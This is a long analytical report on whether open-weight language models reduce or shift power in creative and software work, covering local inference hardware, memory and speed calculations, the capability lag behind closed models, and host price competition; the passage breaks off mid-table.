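# Do open-weight language models reduce or shift the concentration of power in creative and software work?

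## Open-weight models and the kinds of power at stake

An open-weight language model is an AI system that anyone can download, run on any suitable hardware and modify, and that produces text and computer code. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The leading developers (the few companies with the most capable models, in late 2026 chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) keep the files of their strongest models private and sell access as a service.

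*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes two views of how open models affect the distribution of power. Advocates hold that open models pass technology to firms outside the leading group and help them catch up. Critics hold that companies call their products open for the sake of appearances, and that the practice cements the position they already had. The dispute is hard to settle in such broad terms because "power" covers several things. A novelist might gain permanent access to a writing tool but lose income because publishers pay less now that anyone can produce a passable manuscript. Evidence about access to the tool doesn't show how the novelist's pay changes.

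### What a download contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each roughly a short word, and computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. The weights are the numbers inside that function. During training, a developer runs the function over an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

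Using a trained model is called inference. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Each new token takes another pass through the weights, which is why companies count and price model use in tokens. The developer of an open model has already paid for the training, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

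The hardware needed to run a model depends on how many weights it has and how many bits each one occupies. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits and some loss of quality, reduces that to 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Even then, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers, while a model with 8 billion weights could run on a personal computer. The paper distinguishes release from access, because a model that anyone can download for free may still be usable by only a few people.

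Someone who wants to use an open model can therefore run it on their own machine, which is called local inference. Without a big enough machine, they can rent one from a cloud company and load the weights there, or buy output from a host, a company that runs models on its own servers. A host's customers are subject to its prices and rules, much like OpenAI's customers, except that other hosts can load the same weights.

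Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change what it does. A publisher might fine-tune a model on its house style, or a software firm on its own code. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes far more memory (3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B) than running it. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged, though this sometimes reduces performance.

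With a closed model, users send text to the developer's service, or a partner's, and get text back. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes closed models by access to the weights: users cannot download them or move them to other computers, and the developer forbids, mediates or oversees any fine-tuning. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but the altered model stays on machines the customer does not control.

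### Open weights and open source

Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition requires more than downloadable weights, although many people call any downloadable model "open source". The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe it, say where it came from and explain how it was processed. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Reimagining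 Open Source and Openness in AI* that this compromise remains contested, since some people regard training data as equivalent to source code.

Unlike an open-source model, an open-weight model only has to have its weights released, and this report counts it as open whatever its licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models whose developers had disclosed available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, when open-weight models that were not open-source were downloaded more than open-source ones for the first time.

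The missing pieces affect power mainly over time. Someone with only the weights can run, probe and fine-tune the model, but cannot repeat the training or, as the Open Source Initiative points out, find where in the process a bias came in. Anyone who wants a better version next year depends on the same developer, or another with a similar budget, releasing one openly.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term "commons-governed" for models that have an open licence and whose makers collectively govern every layer that went into them. BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteers built over a year with coordination from Hugging Face, comes fairly close. Hardly any model that programmers or writers download today does, and they receive a finished model with no say in the next one.

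### Seven kinds of power

The table separates seven kinds of power that open weights might affect. The examples are meant to illustrate the boundaries between them.

| Kind of power | What it is | In writing | In programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Being able to produce a given piece of writing or software at all | A tenant with little formal English drafts a complaint to a landlord | A shopkeeper with no training builds a stock-control program |
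| Pricing power | Being able to charge well above cost without losing customers | A translation agency accepts a steep price rise because only one model handles its languages well | A software firm pays more per token because its tools work with a single model |
| Access control | Being able to decide who may use a tool and for what, and to change or withdraw it | A developer closes a novelist's account halfway through a book | A developer retires the model version on which a company built its product |
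| Bargaining power | What a worker or firm can demand because others cannot easily replace it | A copywriter holds out for a higher fee because the client knows nobody as good | The one engineer who understands an old payroll system negotiates a raise |
| Infrastructure control | Control of the chips, software, hubs and platforms that others need in order to work or to reach an audience | An online bookshop decides which self-published novels its customers see | A code-hosting site changes the terms on which projects can use it |
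| Default-setting | Deciding the values, style and limits a model has when nobody changes them | A model leaves a political massacre out of a history essay | A model reaches for the same software library whenever the user names none |
| Strategic power | The advantage over rivals and governments that comes from holding the most capable AI | A company has an unreleased model that writes more persuasive propaganda than any state can obtain | A company's unreleased model finds flaws in other people's software before they do |

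Capability is power to do something, whereas the other six kinds are power over somebody else, and this difference causes much of the confusion in the debate. When the shopkeeper learns to make a stock-control program, the programmer who used to sell such programs loses bargaining power, even though nobody has behaved badly and no company has grown stronger. The same event counts as empowerment under one kind of power and as a loss under another.

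Smith and colleagues divide power in open AI differently, into three forms that all feed into what they call agenda-setting. Definitional power is the authority to say what "open" means, which matters because regulators may attach duties or exemptions to the word. Normative power, called default-setting in this report, is the capacity to build values into a model. Their example is DeepSeek's model, which users found would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Infrastructural power includes both deciding what to release and on what conditions, and owning computing power, platforms and toolkits such as PyTorch, whose owners can shape how everybody else builds models. The table separates release decisions from ownership because publishing weights gives up much of the developer's control over access but does not change who owns the chips. Smith and colleagues are concerned with the AI field itself, so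 their scheme does not cover the prices that users pay or the wages of people who write or program for a living.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses a broader scheme that distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. It also counts certain AI systems as holders of power in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises. This scheme may suit constitutional design, but it is too coarse for a question about open weights because it treats a seller's pricing power and a freelancer's bargaining power as the same kind, economic. Cheap models could well reduce both, which would help customers and hurt freelancers.

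*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which addresses the most closely related question, identifies four different aims that companies called "democratising AI": letting more people use AI, letting more people take part in developing it, distributing the profits, and distributing influence over decisions about it. Wider use corresponds roughly to capability. Wider participation in development overlaps with default-setting, because whoever can fine-tune a model can change its default behaviour. Profits go to whoever has pricing power, though Seger and colleagues consider taxes and pledged donations as remedies, rather than competition. Influence over decisions involves access control and default-setting, but they want the affected public to decide collectively.

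That last difference creates a conflict. Suppose most citizens would prefer to restrict a model because it makes fraud easy. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can override that preference. More people can then use and develop the model, but collective governance becomes harder. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access is good only insofar as it suits the people it affects, and they prefer to call it "broad accessibility" rather than democracy. The phrase "power spreads" calls for the same caution, since it describes who can do what and leaves open whether the result is welcome.

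### The argument that open weights spread power

Supporters of open models often state the conclusion without the steps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that open weights lower barriers to entry, foster competition and counter the concentration of AI capability in a few well-resourced firms. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, is itself a developer of open models. CSET makes a more guarded version of the claim: more people may be able to use AI and do research on it without relying on a handful of companies. Written out for writing and programming, the argument runs:

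1. Good text and working software used to take money or specialist skill.
2. A language model supplies part of that skill at low cost.
3. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can raise the price of their copies or take them back.
4. So power moves from the few who had the money, the skill or the model to the many who did not.

The first two premises are plausible, but neither depends on a model being open. To illustrate the benefits of wider use, Seger and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which can help people with little schooling or a weak grasp of the language write a formal complaint, and GitHub Copilot, which helps less experienced developers write code. Both are closed products. People don't need a model on their own laptop to get this help, provided the closed service is cheap and the company lets them use it.

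Only the premise about downloaded copies is specific to open-weight models. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company offering a model over the internet can block a user at any time or change the model without notice, while a local copy stays the same version and depends on no outside party. Tse and colleagues, writing about risk, point out that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll the model back. They call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A leak can have the same effect. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had leaked them onto a file-sharing network, where they remained available.

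We can therefore test any claim about open weights by asking whether the claimed effect would still occur if the same model, equally good and equally cheap, were available only through its developer's service. If it would, the cause is cheap AI; if not, the cause is open weights. The tenant would still have the letter, but the novelist would no longer be protected against losing an account in the middle of a book. Researchers who study misuse already reason this way when they ask for the "marginal risk" of an open model over closed models and older technology, and CSET's survey of benefits and risks marks every effect that closed models largely share.

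The phrase "equally cheap" is a weakness in the test. A closed service may be cheap because its developer fears losing customers to open models, in which case openness has helped the tenant by keeping the price down. Where an effect depends on price, one also has to ask whether the closed service would have cost the same if no open model existed. Answering this requires evidence about prices, because imagining the alternative cannot show what the service would have cost.

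A permanent copy of a model directly weakens the developer's control over access and its pricing power, because the copy's owner can ignore the developer's rules and later price changes. The owner can also fine-tune the copy, which weakens the developer's power to set defaults. We can't infer anything about bargaining power from the copy's permanence, and we can infer very little about control of infrastructure, since the owner still needs a processor, electricity and somewhere to publish. If closed models improve and the open model's developer stops releasing new versions, the owner keeps a tool that nobody can withdraw but that fewer and fewer clients want to pay for. Strategic power depends on the newest models almost by definition, so a permanent right to use last year's model may barely affect it.

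### Reduction, shift and the concentration index

Open weights reduce a kind of power when people come to depend less on the few who hold it and no other small group gains a comparable hold over them. They shift power when people remain dependent, but on someone else. For example, a magazine might drop a closed model and buy the output of an open one from a host. If ten hosts sell that output and the magazine can switch between them in an afternoon, pricing power has fallen. But if all ten rent their processors from one company that can raise its charges at will, some of the power has moved to that company. Mixed results are likely, because one kind of power can shrink while another moves or stays where it was.

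Economists have a standard measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index or HHI. One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and close to zero when the market is split among many tiny firms. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so the firm with 40 percent of this market accounts for over half of the total. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, so this market would easily qualify.

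The index doesn't record which firm holds which share. If the firm with 40 percent and the firm with 10 percent changed places, the index would still be 3,000. It can therefore show a reduction in concentration, but not a shift from one dominant firm to another. Longpre and colleagues addressed this by tracking both the index and which firms held the shares. On Hugging Face, Google, Meta and OpenAI together held between 40 and 60 percent of downloads before late 2022 and had become marginal by 2025. Concentration fell for much of that period as volunteers and unaffiliated users took their place. It began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for 14 percent of recent downloads. The decline of the three American companies thus mostly reduced concentration at first, and later partly shifted it to other firms.

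Even that result applies only to the market Longpre and colleagues measured, which excludes closed models. They cite earlier work that gave closed models 80 percent of all use and 95 percent of revenue. If open models have the other fifth of use, how that use is divided among developers can change the concentration index for the whole market by at most 400 points (20 squared). That is the difference between one developer holding the entire fifth and thousands holding tiny shares of it. Use could become much more evenly spread among open models while the whole market stayed well above the threshold for high concentration.

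A more fundamental objection to reading power from market shares is that they also don't measure it directly. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, defines market power as a firm's ability to influence its own price, which in practice means keeping it above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Market shares do reflect that ability in one textbook model, where firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to make. In that model, the average margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. With an HHI of 0.30 and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 15 percent of the price.

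Syverson then works through a model with the opposite result. Firms differ in their costs and sell products that are partial substitutes. As buyers become more willing to switch, the expensive producers drop out, the efficient ones gain sales, and margins fall, so concentration rises even though market power declines. Open weights could plausibly create such a market among hosts, because two hosts running the same weights sell nearly the same thing. The cheapest host might win most of the business and still have to price close to cost, since its customers could easily switch.

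Market shares are therefore indirect evidence about pricing power, and useful evidence about infrastructure control when the market is chips or hubs. Most of the other kinds of power require different evidence. Bargaining power shows in fees, wages and contract terms, and default-setting power shows in what models write when users leave the settings alone. Even a company with very few customers can have total control over their access. A developer with 2 percent of the market adds only 4 points to the index, but it can still switch off the only tool that a particular translator or programmer has learned to work with.

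## What a writer or programmer can run on their own machine

Running a model locally protects people against a company that withdraws the model or raises its price, but only if their machines are powerful enough. In December 2026, a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can run an open model that solves three-fifths of the problems on one software-engineering test. The strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs nearly sixty times as much memory.

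### From download to answer

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller model, on December 4, 2026. Unsloth, a company that makes software for local models, begins its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B* with an open-source desktop application for Windows, macOS or Linux, where the user searches for the model, picks one of several file sizes and downloads it. Users who prefer commands can start the model with a single line in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). The commands on the download page for Moonshot AI's larger *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* are just as short, so skill isn't what keeps that model off home computers.

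The file sizes differ because of quantization. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value. If the permitted values in a block are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. Unsloth does this once for each model and publishes the results, so the user only has to choose a size.

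When the user opens the model, the software copies the weights from disk into memory. On most PCs the best place for them is the graphics card's memory, which delivers data much faster than the computer's main memory. On recent Macs, all the processors share one pool of memory. If the weights don't fit on the graphics card, the software can leave some of them in main memory and run more slowly. Qwen4-35B-A3B also has a large lookup table of text patterns, which can stay on disk because the model uses only a few rows at a time. At 8 bits the full download is 62.3 GB, of which 40.5 GB has to go into memory.

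The model then processes the prompt, many tokens at once, and saves intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. After that it generates the answer one token at a time. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user waits for that too. Unsloth's guide to Qwen4-35B-A3B allows up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on long tasks.

### How much memory a model needs

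This formula gives the minimum:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion, storage at 4 bits comes to:

27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB

2,800 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB

问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same figure for Kimi's 4-bit weights and 5,600 GB for 16-bit weights, and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it. Nvidia's H100 processor holds 80 GB, so the 4-bit weights would fill 18 of them. Solaiman and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $25,000 each, so the processors alone would cost about $450,000.

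Real files are usually larger than the formula suggests, because the people who quantize a model keep its most sensitive weights at higher precision. The label "1-bit" is especially imprecise. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* lists the 1-bit version of a model with 428 billion weights at 129.4 GB, or 2.4 bits per weight.

A model also needs memory for the results it saves as it processes a text, and the amount grows with the text's length. In a standard design, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token. In a model with 48 layers, 1,024 numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 48 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.2 megabytes. A short story of 5,000 tokens would need 1 GB, and a novel of 130,000 tokens would need about 26 GB, nearly twice as much as the 4-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. Developers have found ways to reduce this. For example, Moonshot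 replaced some of the layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro that draw on the entire text with ones that need less memory. Even so, a small computer may not have enough memory to use a model's advertised limit of a million tokens. Unsloth suggests a 3-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B for machines with 18 GB, but only for short texts.

### How fast it runs

For a single user, the slowest part of inference is usually fetching the weights from memory, so the speed has a ceiling:

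tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

Bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers data to the processor. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. At 4 bits per weight, the processor has to read 13.5 GB each time. A laptop with a bandwidth of 150 GB per second therefore can't produce more than 11 tokens per second. A graphics card with 1,000 GB per second raises the limit to 74.

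Qwen4-35B-A3B has more weights but runs faster, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains 256 blocks of weights called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects eight of them, and one further expert is always used. The model therefore reads only about 3.8 billion of its 35 billion weights per token, or 1.9 GB at 4 bits, which raises the two ceilings to 79 and 526 tokens per second. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Unsloth likewise advises keeping all of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash in memory, although the model uses only 23 billion of its 428 billion weights per token.

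Actual speeds are lower than these ceilings because the processor also has to read the saved results and do the arithmetic. Aleinikov (2026), in *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)*, gives 60 to 77 tokens per second on a Mac. That is faster than people read, so a writer who asks for a paragraph will hardly notice the wait. The wait is longer when the model reasons before answering. At 70 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take just under five minutes, and at the dense model's 11 tokens per second they take about half an hour.

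A host can get far more out of its processors than a person at home can, because it serves many users at once. On one H200, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, Qwen4-35B-A3B produces about 330 tokens per second for a single user and about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous users, according to oaoage. Each of the 64 gets about 42 tokens per second, fewer than the owner of the Mac, but the processor's total output is about eight times higher. Output rises because the processor can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to several users' tokens. The gain is far less than 64-fold, partly because different tokens need different experts.

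### Buying a graphics card or paying a host

Someone who buys hardware to avoid a host's charges recovers the money after a certain number of tokens:

millions of tokens = price of hardware ÷ (host's price − own electricity cost, both per million tokens)

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, at under $2,500, as a copy of its finding on Longterm Wiki shows. Suppose the card costs $2,500, the computer draws 500 watts and produces 150 tokens per second, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens take 1.85 hours and about 19 cents of electricity. If a host charged $1 per million tokens for the same model, the buyer would break even after:

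2,500 ÷ (1.00 − 0.19) ≈ 3,100 million tokens

The card would have to run day and night for about eight months to produce that many tokens. A programmer whose tools generate 2 million tokens every working day would need about six years, and a novelist who generates 20,000 a day would need about 600 years. If the host charged 15 cents, the buyer would never break even, because the electricity alone costs more.

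A card that costs twice as much takes twice as long to pay off. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a host's price for that model at $10 per million output tokens. Compared with that price, the buyer would break even much sooner, after about 255 million tokens, or 20 days of continuous work. But the card can't run Kimi, so this comparison makes sense only for tasks on which the small model does equally well.

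Hosts also charge for the text customers send. A coding tool that rereads a large project many times may cost more for input than for output, so running the model locally breaks even sooner. Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. For most other people, saving money is a poor reason to run a model at home. Better reasons are that nobody can withdraw the model and that private manuscripts or code never leave the machine.

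Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge with open models, while only 17 percent complained of poor performance.

### How much quality a smaller machine gives up

Home users lose quality because they compress models more heavily and have to choose smaller ones. Unsloth measures the effect of compression by checking how often the quantized model and the original rank the same next token first. For MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the two agree 98 percent of the time at 4 bits, 91.5 percent at 2 bits and 89.9 percent at 1 bit. On coding, they agree 97.6 percent of the time at 4 bits and 91.2 percent at 2 bits.

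At 91 percent agreement, the compressed model's first choice differs from the original's about once in every eleven tokens. A difference may only replace one synonym with another, so not every difference is an error, but a single wrong token can be enough to make a program fail. A software company ran these tests on its own files, and they measure similarity to the original model rather than success at a task. They still suggest that 4 bits is a sensible choice for code and that anything below 3 is risky.

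Model size usually matters more. The most common measure of a model's ability is the Intelligence Index, a single score that the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the leading closed model on this index, and the best that could run on one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. A graphics processor can be a gaming card or a data-centre chip with far more memory. If Mozilla counted both, the gap for a gaming card would be at least 23 points.

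Mozilla used version 4.1.1 of the index. The table gives later scores, from October for Kimi K3.1 Pro and December for the others. The December scores come from 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Kimi's memory figure was calculated with the formula, and the others come from Unsloth's guides, including *Inkling 2 Mini* and *Mistral Large 4*.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Memory at 4 bits | Intelligence Index |
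|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 | 5.4 | 17–18 GB | 20 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 | 3.8 | 20.5–24.7 GB | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 52 | 630 GB | 26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 1,400 GB | 46 |

The leading closed model in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the index. If the index kept the same scale until December, Qwen4-35B-A3B is 33 points behind it. The index changed its tests after September, so this gap doesn't show that models run on home computers have lost ten points since then.

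Mistral Large 4 needs over 25 times as much memory as Qwen4-35B-A3B but scores only one point higher. Unsloth offers a 1-bit version of Mistral Large 4 that fits on a Mac with 256 GB and matches the original on 91 percent of tokens, but the owner of such a Mac would probably do just as well with the Qwen model. Buying more memory helps only if somebody has released a much better model that fits in it.

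Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that anyone with an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, could run small models that matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

Scores from 2026 fit that range. Epoch AI also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The hosted version of an earlier Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, released in February 2026, scored 145. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147, so the small model was at least ten months behind. The margin of error runs from 141 to 151, which could change that gap by several months.

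### How far the best open model trails the best closed one

People who can afford a server or a host have a shorter wait. Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

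How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the subject. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model at cybersecurity, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

The measured lag also depends on how many benchmarks are used. Dborin's *Prediction* (June 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't trust the result and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout.

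The lag between open-weight and closed models had not reached zero by December 3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models that day on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to keep the same scale over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

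Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grew by a day each day after that, because no open model did better. Lags are therefore comparable only at the same point in the release cycle. At release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was shorter than those of its predecessor Kimi K3 (95 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days), and slightly shorter than that of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days). By this measure, open models were about as close to the best closed ones in late 2026 as in the summer of 2024, with longer lags in between.

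When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, the gap between the best open and closed models went from 3 points to 12 because the tests changed. The models were the same, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 55 on version 4.3.2, scored 46 on version 5. The gap did not widen afterwards. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it at about 11 to 12 points in early December.

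The new version may still be more accurate. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60 percent of the index. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and if makers of open models do so more than their competitors, the old version overrated their models relative to closed ones. Another explanation is that the new tests cover subjects in which closed models are stronger. One of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, consists of scientific research tasks and counts for 15 percent of the index. In 问舟's comparison, Kimi scored 38.1 on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3. If Artificial Analysis obtained similar results, that test alone accounts for nearly 4 of the 12 points (25.2 × 0.15).

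A private coding test in the same index shows the opposite pattern. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 25.7 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5 percent. On the index as a whole, Gemini led DeepSeek by 18 points. The secrecy of the questions therefore can't explain the entire gap, and a programmer who only wants acceptable changes to existing code may not notice it.

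All these measurements compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Which tasks need a server

A local model can handle much well-defined programming work. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, the local model Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 61.8 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75.5 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A programmer who asks for one fix at a time and checks each result could reasonably work with Qwen4-35B-A3B.

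Qwen4-35B-A3B does much worse on jobs that a model must complete alone over many steps. Terminal-Bench tests models on realistic command-line tasks and checks the outcome strictly. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 21.2 percent on version 4.1. On version 4.0, which is not strictly comparable, Kimi's own announcement reports 65.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap of over 40 points is probably too large for the change of version to explain. Anyone who wants a model to finish such a job unattended needs a large model, and therefore a server.

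For some work, even the best open model on a server isn't enough. On Program Bench, which tests writing whole programs, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 31.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 65 percent. Kimi also looks weaker in real use than in its best benchmark results. Agent Arena, which estimates models' performance from users' reactions, ranked it first among open models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

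There is much less evidence on writing, because the Intelligence Index contains no test of fiction or style. The closest substitute is office work. In September, Mozilla found that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional tasks, which means it would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Moonshot admitted that K3 also trailed in conversational polish. By November, on a slightly newer version of the test, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which would win about 53 percent of comparisons. The best open model therefore produces office documents nearly as good as those of Claude Opus 5.5, but running it requires access to a server.

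What a small model can do for a writer depends mostly on memory. A letter or a chapter fits easily on a 24 GB machine, and the model can redraft it faster than the writer can read it. Checking a long novel for contradictions is harder, because the text may need more memory than the model. A server has enough memory, but the model may still miss the relevant passage. When Mozilla compared how well models retrieve several facts from a million-token text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 percent.

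A novelist who loses their account with an AI provider halfway through a book could keep drafting and revising with a local model, chapter by chapter. A software firm that relies on models that work unattended for hours would need a hosting company that runs one of the largest open models.

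## How open models limit what AI companies can charge

A software firm that buys an open model's output from a host can switch to another host that runs the same weights. This keeps the host's price close to its costs and gives the firm an alternative when a closed developer charges too much. In 2026, competition from open models probably helped lower prices for routine work. Anthropic could still charge several times the average price because many buyers thought its models were better at difficult programming.

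### Why hosts undercut each other

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives examples from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to dozens of developers and hosts. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold the closed model GPT-5, while 16 hosts sold the open model DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

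Suppose a host spends 60 cents on computing for every million tokens and charges $1. A second host with the same costs can load the same weights, charge 90 cents and still make a profit. The first host has to cut its price or lose customers. The price keeps falling until it barely covers the processors, electricity, staff and any licence fee the model's developer charges hosts. The price doesn't have to cover training, because the hosts never paid for it.

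Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in log price. Model size probably matters more, since a small model costs less to run however many hosts offer it.

For a given piece of work, the open model's price also sets a ceiling on what a closed developer can charge:

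highest closed price = open price + value of better quality + cost of switching

Above a certain price, a buyer does better by switching to an open model. That price differs between buyers because they value quality differently and some can switch more easily than others.

### One coding job at October 2026 prices

Suppose a coding tool reads 3 million tokens and writes 0.5 million to add a feature to a program. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives that open model's list price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The job costs:

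Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 × $2 + 0.5 × $10 = $11

Claude Opus 5.5: 3 × $4 + 0.5 × $20 = $22

A firm that pays its programmers $60 an hour is better off with Opus if it saves them more than 11 minutes per job. A firm that already uses Opus would also have to adapt its instructions, tests and tools to Kimi. That might take 40 hours and cost $2,400, which the firm would recover after about 220 jobs. This would take about 22 working days at ten jobs a day, but about nine years at two jobs a month. Anthropic therefore has less room to overcharge its heaviest users than its occasional ones.

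The comparison assumes both models use the same number of tokens. Models divide text into tokens differently, and some write much longer reasoning before they answer. If Kimi needed twice as many tokens as Opus, the same job would cost as much on either model. List prices also exclude the discounts developers give on text they have recently processed, which can be large for a coding tool that sends the same files repeatedly.

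Failed attempts can matter more than either. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that a cheaper model that fails more often costs more per finished task, once one counts the human time spent on failures. The test results for these two models suggest that this depends on the task. If a test score is the chance of success and the firm repeats the job until it succeeds, the average cost is the price of one attempt divided by the score:

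| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | $11 ÷ 0.755 = $14.57 | $22 ÷ 0.742 = $29.65 |
| Program Bench (writing whole programs) | $11 ÷ 0.315 = $34.92 | $22 ÷ 0.65 = $33.85 |

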